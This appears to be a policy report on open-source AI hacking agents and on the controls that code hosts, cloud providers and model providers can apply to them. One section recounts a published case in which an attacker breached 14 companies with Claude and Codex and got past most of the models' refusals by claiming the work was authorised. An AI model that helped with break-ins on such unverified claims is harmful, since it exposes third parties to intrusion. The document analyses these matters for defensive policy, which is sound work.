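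Check Point (2025), a security company, found people on criminal forums discussing the tool within 12 hours after new flaws in Citrix's NetScaler network equipment were disclosed. One poster claimed a successful attack, and some users offered lists of vulnerable machines for sale. These posts are good evidence of interest in the tool but weaker evidence of its use, because people who sell access on a forum have a reason to exaggerate. Daily Security Review described attackers reportedly using the tool for whole break-ins.

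Firmer evidence came eight months later, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attacker with suspected links to China who targeted a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. The attacker used HexStrike AI for reconnaissance and Strix to find and confirm flaws. Google's analysts examined the activity itself rather than relying on boasts, but Google does not report whether either company was breached.

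There is no public sign that GitHub restricted either tool. Leaving them unrestricted would fit GitHub's rule, because the attacker seems to have run both programs on other machines and did not need GitHub during the attack.

### What survives a removal

ARTEX, another open-source hacking agent, is the best test of removal so far. It appeared on GitHub in July or August 2026, and attackers were abusing it by August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer acknowledged the abuse on 8 October, denied responsibility and eventually took the project down.

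Removing ARTEX did not stop new installations. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal, which it dates to 8 October. *FBI* attributes the continued spread to forks, modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Some panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, and publicity may have attracted new users, so the figures don't show that removal made matters worse.

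Strix would be at least as hard to remove. Deleting a public project on GitHub doesn't delete its forks, and Strix has many. It also has copies on Gitee, a Chinese code host.

| Who removes Strix | What would survive |
|---|---|
| Its makers delete the GitHub project | About 2,100 forks, the PyPI package, the Gitee copies |
| GitHub removes the project and every linked fork | The PyPI package, the Gitee copies, copies uploaded separately |
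| GitHub and PyPI both remove everything they can find | The Gitee copies, and whatever people have already downloaded |

If GitHub missed one fork in a hundred, 21 would remain, and an attacker needs only one. Many forks are probably old and unmaintained, so they would gradually become less useful. But this is a weaker obstacle than it used to be, because an attacker can use a coding agent to update an old copy.

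A few determined users can also do most of the harm. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru saw 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI, which ThreatBook later withdrew. The article links the tool to a campaign that compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. Even a removal that discouraged most casual downloaders might not have stopped that attacker.

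Removing a hacking agent such as Strix could make accidents more likely. A student who searched for it afterwards would find forks by strangers, and would have no easy way to tell which one had the latest fixes or whether somebody had added malware.

### Withdrawing malicious copies

Removal is much easier to justify when a package attacks the people who install it. In early 2026, attackers used a stolen access token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many models and is used by both Strix and CAI. The malware ran during installation and stole passwords and keys. An agent's container would not have protected the operator, because she normally installs the framework directly on her own computer.

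According to PyPI's report on the attacks, the first warning arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. By then it had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. If the downloads were spread evenly, about 62,000 came before the first warning, so even an immediate response to it would have prevented only about half. In a similar attack on another package, Telnyx, trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine, but that still took 3 hours 42 minutes from upload.

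An installation delay would have worked better. PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore any version less than three days old, which would have avoided both attacks. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises scanning for known vulnerabilities and lets users override the delay for a single installation. If everyone waited, fewer victims would report malicious releases, but researchers would still scan new uploads. The delay is well worth having for a hobbyist, who rarely needs a new release on the day it appears.

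### Signatures, warnings and labels

A signed release would help the student tell the official package from a fake. PyPI lets projects publish directly from GitHub with short-lived credentials and attach a signed record of where the files came from. Its package pages show whether this record exists. The record would also have helped with LiteLLM, because an attacker with a stolen token can't easily reproduce a project's usual record. But a signature shows only where a package came from, not whether it is safe, and Cyberspike could have signed Villager.

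Maintainers can also mark a bad version as "yanked". PyPI then shows their reason at the top of that version's page, as it does for an old release of the game VillageWars. Installers normally skip a yanked version unless the user asks for it by number. The maintainers of a hacking agent could yank a release that shipped with a dangerous default. GitHub could display a similar notice for known flaws such as the one in PentAGI. Neither notice would reach people who had already installed the program, so the program would need to check for warnings when it starts.

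Code hosts could ask the maintainers of each hacking agent to declare how it is isolated. The declaration could state whether commands run in a container, whether that container can use the Docker socket, what it can connect to, and which actions need approval. GitHub could show the answers beside the download link. PentAGI's developer, VXControl, would then have to settle whether the agent's workers can use the socket.

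Maintainers might give wrong answers, especially if a good label attracted users. GitHub could catch some of these errors by running the agent against a practice target and inspecting its container. Hugging Face offers a partial precedent. An outside company scans models hosted there for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Checking an agent's isolation would take more work than scanning a model, so GitHub could start with projects that have more than 1,000 stars.

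A label probably protects fewer people than a safe default, because it works only if the operator reads it and chooses differently. The settings files that UpGuard collected suggest that few users look for extra safety. The label would help most when someone is choosing between two frameworks, but it would not stop an attacker.

### What small teams would lose

Many defenders argue that restrictions hurt them more than they hurt attackers. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that when GitHub removed the ProxyLogon demonstration code, defenders could no longer use it to study the flaws and work out how to detect an attack, while attackers continued to exploit them on a huge scale. Tenable sells security software and has an interest in access to such code, but large companies like Tenable can also write their own exploits, which a two-person consultancy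 often can't do.

Some security professionals think developers shouldn't release these agents publicly. In CSO Online's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* (2026), David Shipley calls releasing them irresponsible. That argument is strongest before release, when there are no forks and the developer can still limit who gets the program. A code host would struggle to act on it even on the day of release, because GitHub would have had little evidence then to distinguish ARTEX from Strix.

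Once an agent is widely available, the case for continuing to host it is stronger than the case for removing it. If GitHub had removed Strix after Google's report in May 2026, the attacker Google described would have kept a working copy. The consultancy would have lost its source of updates and might have had trouble explaining to clients why it was using a banned tool. Signatures, isolation labels and safer defaults would let the consultancy keep the same program and make accidents less likely. These measures would not have stopped the attacker, but removal probably wouldn't have either.

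## Rules of hosting companies and model providers

A hacking agent needs a network connection, and often a rented server and a model that runs on another company's computers. The companies that supply these can cut off an agent in the middle of a test. GitHub can't do this, because a code host has little influence over an agent once somebody has downloaded it.

### What the hosting companies allow

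The large cloud companies readily let customers test their own rented servers. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* says customers needn't notify Google if the test affects only their own projects. Microsoft stopped requiring approval for tests of Azure, its cloud service, in June 2017. Neither company's page makes clear whether a consultant may use a rented server to test a client's system hosted elsewhere.

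Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires no approval for penetration tests "against or from" resources in the customer's account. However, it forbids customers to violate the security of any network or computer, and it lists port scanning as reportable abuse. A consultant with her client's permission can therefore still face a complaint, and she needs to have that permission ready if one arrives.

DigitalOcean is stricter. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits scanning any system without permission, and a separate clause requires the company's written consent for security research "on or using the Services". An answer to *Hello, I want to ask*, a question on DigitalOcean's community site, says that customers may scan servers whose owners have agreed, but doesn't mention asking DigitalOcean as well. Customers agreed to the policy, so a careful consultant would also ask for DigitalOcean's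 consent.

The German company Hetzner has the strictest rule. Its *Cloud and vServer Service Agreement* bans "the scanning of foreign networks or foreign IP addresses" and states no exception for authorised tests. Under a literal reading, a consultant who scans a client's network from a Hetzner server breaks the agreement even with a signed contract from the client.

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that a customer should ask the company before testing.

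| Host | Scanning outside systems | Notice or consent | Traffic limits | After a complaint or alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Yes, with the owner's permission | None for penetration tests; 14 business days' notice for large stress tests | No flooding; possible slowing above 25 gigabits a second | Possible block if the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours |
| Google Cloud | Unconfirmed | None for tests of the customer's own projects | Unconfirmed | Warning, with an answer to any appeal within two business days |
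| Azure | Unconfirmed | None for tests of the customer's own resources | Unconfirmed | Possible interruption, even of a valid test |
| DigitalOcean | Yes, with the owner's permission | Written consent for security research | No overloading; no figure given | Possible suspension, even for an unintended violation |
| Hetzner | No | No exception stated | No figure in the agreement | Lock on the address or server until the customer fixes the cause |
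| OVHcloud | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The rules also matter when the client's website is on one of these clouds. A 2022 copy of AWS's *Penetration Testing* bans any testing tool that can overload a server, unless the tester can switch that ability off. The customer must confirm before the test that the tool won't overload anything. That is reasonable for a scanner with a fixed list of functions, but a hacking agent's model can write a new script at any point, and a script that sends requests too fast could overload a server just as a deliberate flood would. A limit on total traffic at the operator's proxy or firewall is probably the closest substitute for the off switch AWS asks for.

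Customers remain responsible for accidents. Microsoft holds testers responsible for damage to other customers if the testers break its rules, and the AWS policy had a similar term. DigitalOcean also holds a customer responsible for what other people do with her account, including unauthorized users. If a hostile target hijacks a customer's agent and uses her server to attack someone, she could lose the server.

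### From a victim's log to a suspended server

Suppose a consultant runs her agent on a rented AWS server. At 11 p.m., the agent follows an out-of-date DNS record and attacks a dentist's website for an hour and a half. At 9 a.m. the next day, the web designer who maintains the site finds hundreds of failed logins from one unfamiliar address.

He looks up the address in WHOIS, a public directory of who holds each block of internet addresses, and learns that it belongs to AWS. In its *Abuse reporting FAQs*, AWS asks for the dates, times and time zone, the source and destination addresses and ports, and log extracts. AWS won't tell him who the customer is, but its staff review the report, notify the consultant and work with her to stop the problem. AWS warns customers that it might block their resources or suspend their account if they don't answer within 24 hours.

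Even if AWS forwarded the report at once and the consultant ignored it, the deadline would not pass until 9 a.m. the following day, 34 hours after the attack began and more than 32 hours after it ended. Suspension could take longer, because AWS sets no deadline for itself and describes suspension as rare. When it does suspend something, it tries to disable only the server involved.

Some hosts require more from victims who report abuse. OVHcloud's *Terms of use for the abuse form* require a complaint to state its legal basis, such as the article of the law that the activity breaks, which a small business's web designer is unlikely to know.

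None of the six companies appears to publish how long it actually takes to act on a report of hacking, so their deadlines are the only guide. Agents can do a lot of hacking before these deadlines pass. In the 24 hours that AWS gives a customer to reply, an agent could complete 16 Shannon runs one after another, or break into the AI Security Institute's hardest network at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican Records* describes one person whose AI tools ran 5,317 commands in 34 sessions and mapped unfamiliar networks within hours.

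Often nobody complains because the victims don't notice, as Fortune reported of the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. The victim's own hosting company may not notice either. OVHcloud's US *Service-Specific Terms for Products and Services* include protection against attempts to overload a server but exclude password guessing and the exploitation of security flaws, both of which hacking agents do often.

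An abuse report is therefore a poor way to prevent an operator's first accident, but it can prevent a second, because a careless operator may not know about her mistake until the notice arrives.

Automatic detection is faster because it doesn't depend on the victim reporting the attack. Hetzner's *Guideline for locked products* (2020) lists network scans and attacks among the common reasons for locking a server. Hetzner emails the customer a log of the suspicious traffic and unlocks the server only after the customer has completely fixed the cause. Microsoft also checks Azure's outgoing traffic for abuse. In its documentation for Azure in China, it warns that these checks sometimes flag legitimate tests and advises customers to keep authorisation documents at hand to shorten the delay.

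These systems examine only traffic. Hetzner says it has no access to the software on a customer's server and can't tell what caused an alert. *Hetzner blocks my server due to "Portscan"*, a February 2020 post on a forum for volunteers who run internet time servers, claims that Hetzner mistook ordinary replies to time requests for a scan. The log extract in the post is consistent with this, because all the traffic left from the port that time servers use. An honest customer can lose a working server this way, so a warning is a better response than a lock when the only evidence is a pattern of connections.

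### Limits on outgoing traffic

Limits on traffic volume are too high to catch most hacking agents. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Testing Policy* says AWS may slow some traffic above 25 gigabits a second, or above 100 gigabits a second on other routes. The example scan in PentAGI's documentation sends 10,000 packets a second. At the smallest usual packet size, that is about 5 megabits a second, or one five-thousandth of the lower AWS figure. A sample alert in Hetzner's guideline has a threshold of 100,000 packets a second, ten times the rate of PentAGI's scan.

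Hosts can't simply lower these limits, because popular websites and video services send far more traffic than a hacking agent does. Many attacks also need very little traffic.

A limit on new destinations would fit the problem better. A web server mostly replies to computers that contact it first, while an agent scanning the internet starts connections to many unfamiliar addresses. A host could let each new server start connections to up to 50 unfamiliar addresses an hour, not counting replies. The consultancy with a 40-subdomain client would stay under this limit. An agent trying to reach 9,000 targets, as one of Anthropic's models did, would need seven and a half days, and the host could send a warning within the first hour.

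The figure of 50 is only an example. Some honest customers would need a higher limit and could ask for one. A search engine's crawler contacts thousands of sites, and the university test described earlier covered nearly 8,000 addresses. The control would miss every accident that involves a single wrong target.

### Identity checks and registered addresses

A hosting company that checks customers' passports knows whom to call when a customer's agent attacks a stranger. This would help with careless operators, who have no reason to hide their identity. In the dentist's case, a phone call to the operator at 11:15 p.m. might have prevented most of the attack.

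Identity checks would do much less about criminals, who can use other people's accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic described a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims. Checking every customer's identity would have given a provider the names of the people whose keys he stole. Identity checks also shut out some honest people, such as a teenager learning on practice targets or a researcher with good reason not to give a government document to a foreign company.

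Hosts could also set aside certain addresses for testing. To use one, a consultant would register the target, the dates and the name of the person who gave permission. The address's public record would identify it as a testing address and list her phone number. If her agent strayed from the target, the dentist's web designer could call her directly instead of filling out the abuse form. The host could also block connections from that address to anything except the registered targets, as the consultant's own firewall would, without relying on her to set it up.

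The paperwork for security tests has to be quick. AWS requires 14 business days' notice for stress tests above its limits. A hobbyist who faced that wait for an ordinary test would use a different host or her home connection. A five-minute form with immediate approval would be reasonable. The host couldn't check every permission that quickly, but it could require the proof of control described earlier, a random code on the target's website.

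A client's security team would recognise a registered address and might block it or respond differently, which would spoil a test of whether the team notices a real attack. Such tests would need an exemption, and criminals would use unregistered addresses.

### Practice networks without an exit

Learners don't need to reach anyone else's system. A hosting company could sell them a small private network with an agent, two or three vulnerable targets and no internet access except a narrow route to the model provider. On that network, a learner couldn't attack a stranger's system even by typing the wrong address.

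The host has to enforce this block from outside the rented machines. It should also test the block before each session, since a mistake could leave the connection open, as happened in Anthropic's tests.

AWS currently requires no approval for ordinary penetration tests, but it says customers should submit a request form for "other simulated events," which include capture-the-flag exercises. A student attacking Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable web application, could reasonably wonder which rule applies. A ready-made practice network would remove this uncertainty and cost her only the rent of a few small servers.

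Consultancies and bug-bounty hunters can try out a new agent on a practice network, but this can't replace a test of the real target.

### An agent on a home connection

Most of the frameworks can run on the operator's laptop at home, where none of these hosting controls apply. The victim's WHOIS search then leads to the operator's internet provider. The provider knows who pays for the connection and can pass on a complaint, but it probably has less experience than a hosting company in judging whether a penetration test was authorised. If it suspends the connection, the whole household goes offline.

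Home connections are fast enough to do damage. One that uploads at 50 megabits a second could in principle carry ten scans like PentAGI's example at once. If the operator uses a VPN, a service that relays traffic through its own servers, the victim sees the VPN company's address, and the company may not keep records that identify the operator.

Stricter hosting rules could push some people towards home connections, where mistakes are harder to trace and the agent is closer to the family's other devices. This is a good reason for hosts to make authorised testing easy. A consultant who can get permission in five minutes will probably keep using the host, which can warn her about mistakes.

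### What model providers allow

A model provider sees the operator's instructions, the tool results and each proposed command, while a hosting company sees connections. The model provider can refuse a request before anything reaches the target. Many operators depend on one even when they run the agent at home.

The three largest Western providers all ban break-ins but treat authorised tests differently. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, allows people to look for vulnerabilities if the system's owner consents. OpenAI's policy forbids compromising another person's system, including through abusive hacking. Google's policy for generative AI bans helping people to damage or disrupt others' services. It says Google may make exceptions where the public benefit is large enough, which gives a two-person consultancy little certainty about whether an ordinary test is allowed.

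Written policies matter less than the filters that apply them, and filters sometimes block permitted work or allow prohibited work. Verified-access programmes are meant to reduce refusals for honest testers. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. At launch, individuals could verify their identity online and companies could request access for a whole team. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 to professionals who do penetration testing and similar work.

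A small consultancy should be able to satisfy such a programme with a company registration and a client contract. A bug-bounty hunter can cite a company's published rules. A self-taught hobbyist has none of these, so a programme that accepts proof of identity suits her better than one that requires proof of profession. She may not need to join one if she only attacks well-known practice targets.

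Verification shows who the customer is but not whether the target's owner has agreed to the test. A verified consultant can still mistype an address, and the looser filters on her account might then let the attack through. Her account also becomes more attractive to thieves. It would be safer for the provider to loosen the filters only for named targets and only until the test ends.

Another approach is to redirect the customer to a weaker model instead of refusing the request. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 redirects some risky requests to a Claude Opus model. An honest tester can then continue, but more slowly. The protection depends on how much harm the weaker model can do, and an older version of Opus did most of the work in the break-ins BGR reported.

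### The amateur who breached 14 companies

In June 2026, OALABS Research published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an unusually complete record of how one attacker got past providers' controls. It draws on more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions that he left on a server. The logs and files document break-ins at at least 14 companies.

The attacker wasn't skilled. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying he often gave vague prompts and let Claude fill in the gaps. He was also careless about his own security. He asked Claude to edit a résumé that contained his full name, location and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. He had installed the agents on someone else's server. The owner discovered the intrusion, copied the whole working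 directory and gave it to OALABS.

It isn't clear that he made any money. Nothing in the logs confirms that he sold data or stole funds, and BGR reports that an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed.

The models' safeguards blocked him ten times in those 1,000 or more sessions, nine times with Claude Opus 4.5 and once with GPT-5.2-Codex. Most of the blocks came after the break-in, when he asked how to make money from stolen data. He got around most of the blocks, mainly by insisting that the work was authorised. According to BGR, he didn't get around Claude's refusal to help him go after the accounts of a private individual and their family. Claude refused because authorised tests don't target specific people.

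This suggests that filters work better on requests no honest tester would make than on the break-in itself, where an attacker's commands look the same as a tester's. A stricter rule, such as suspending an account after three blocks, might have stopped him sooner. But the OALABS researchers set off several blocks themselves while building a tool to read his logs, so the same rule could have suspended them. For this reason, they argue against more refusals of legitimate testing.

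The attacker used a Claude installation that had belonged to a web developer, so an identity check on the account holder would have identified the developer. The attacker compromised the developer's rented Hetzner server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later copied the whole server to one he controlled at another host, Vultr. The logs indicate that he and the developer were using the same Claude instance. An abuse report about the last server would have gone to its owner, who was another of his victims.

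The owner made the discovery about four months after the attacker compromised the developer's server. In the published accounts, this discovery exposed the attacker, and no hosting company or model provider gets credit for it. A provider might have noticed that a web designer's account was suddenly being used to attack companies, perhaps from a new address, and asked the developer to confirm the activity. That might have worked better than asking the attacker to explain himself.

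This is one case, and both models were at least a generation old when OALABS reported it, so newer filters may do better. But Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a broader study by Cisco's Talos group, which found that hackers of all skill levels were easily getting around safeguards, mostly on closed models. Talos worked from logs that attackers had left behind in programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. People who run models privately and clean up afterwards would rarely appear in these logs, so the study can't show what share of attackers use closed models.

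### Models that no provider can switch off

Model providers' rules apply only to people who use their models. Strix's documentation uses an open-weight model in its opening example. An operator who runs such a model on her own machine has no account that a provider could suspend.

The AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months at cyber tasks, so a provider's restriction can keep an ability scarce for about that long. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and by that estimate open-weight models would match it at these tasks between March and June 2026. An attacker could therefore probably have done similar work with an open-weight model by the time OALABS published its report. The OALABS researchers make the same point and name Kimi, a Chinese model, as a likely substitute.

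Hardware is still an obstacle. Even when heavily compressed, a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B needs about 14 GB of memory, which a good gaming computer has but the average student laptop doesn't. The strongest open-weight models need much more, so most hobbyists would have to rent the computing power.

When people rent an open-weight model instead of running it on their own hardware, the hosting company has some control over how they use it. DigitalOcean offers models from DeepSeek and others as a ready-made service, and its policy forbids customers to bypass safeguards or use the models to break the law. Because the requests run on its systems, it could in principle filter them and close abusive accounts. This would be harder if a customer rented a bare server and installed the model herself, because DigitalOcean would then see little more than her network traffic. She could also move to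 a host with looser rules.

Restrictions on closed models are still useful. They give defenders several months to find and fix flaws using the newest models before everyone else has similar models. Careless operators with no reason to avoid the filters will also often stay with closed models, because these are easier to set up than private ones.

### Careless and malicious operators

Some of these controls depend more than others on the operator's cooperation. A careless operator uses her own name and server and the provider's standard settings, while the attacker in the OALABS case used other people's names, servers and settings.

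| Control | Effect on a careless operator | Effect on a malicious operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on scanning | Small, unless the host also detects scans | Almost none |
| Abuse reports | Too late for the first accident, but can prevent a repeat | He moves to another server, and the notice may go to a victim |
| Limit on new destinations | Stops wide scans, but not an attack on one wrong target | Slows each server, so he needs more of them |
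| Identity checks | The host can reach her quickly | Small if he uses stolen accounts |
| Registered test addresses | Large, if the host blocks all other targets | None |
| Practice networks | Large for learners, small for everyone else | None |
| Model providers' filters | Stop some harmful actions and some legitimate ones | Cause delays until he rewords the request or changes models |
| Verified access | Fewer refusals, but no check on the target | Small, and it makes verified accounts worth stealing |

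A quick warning would probably help careless operators more than a tougher penalty. If a host or provider notices an agent contacting an unfamiliar company, it could pause the agent's connection and message the operator's phone, naming the company and asking whether she has permission to test it. A consultant who recognises the mistake would stop the test, and one who has permission would lose only a minute. The warning wouldn't stop an attacker, who would say yes, unless he had stolen the account and the message went to its owner.
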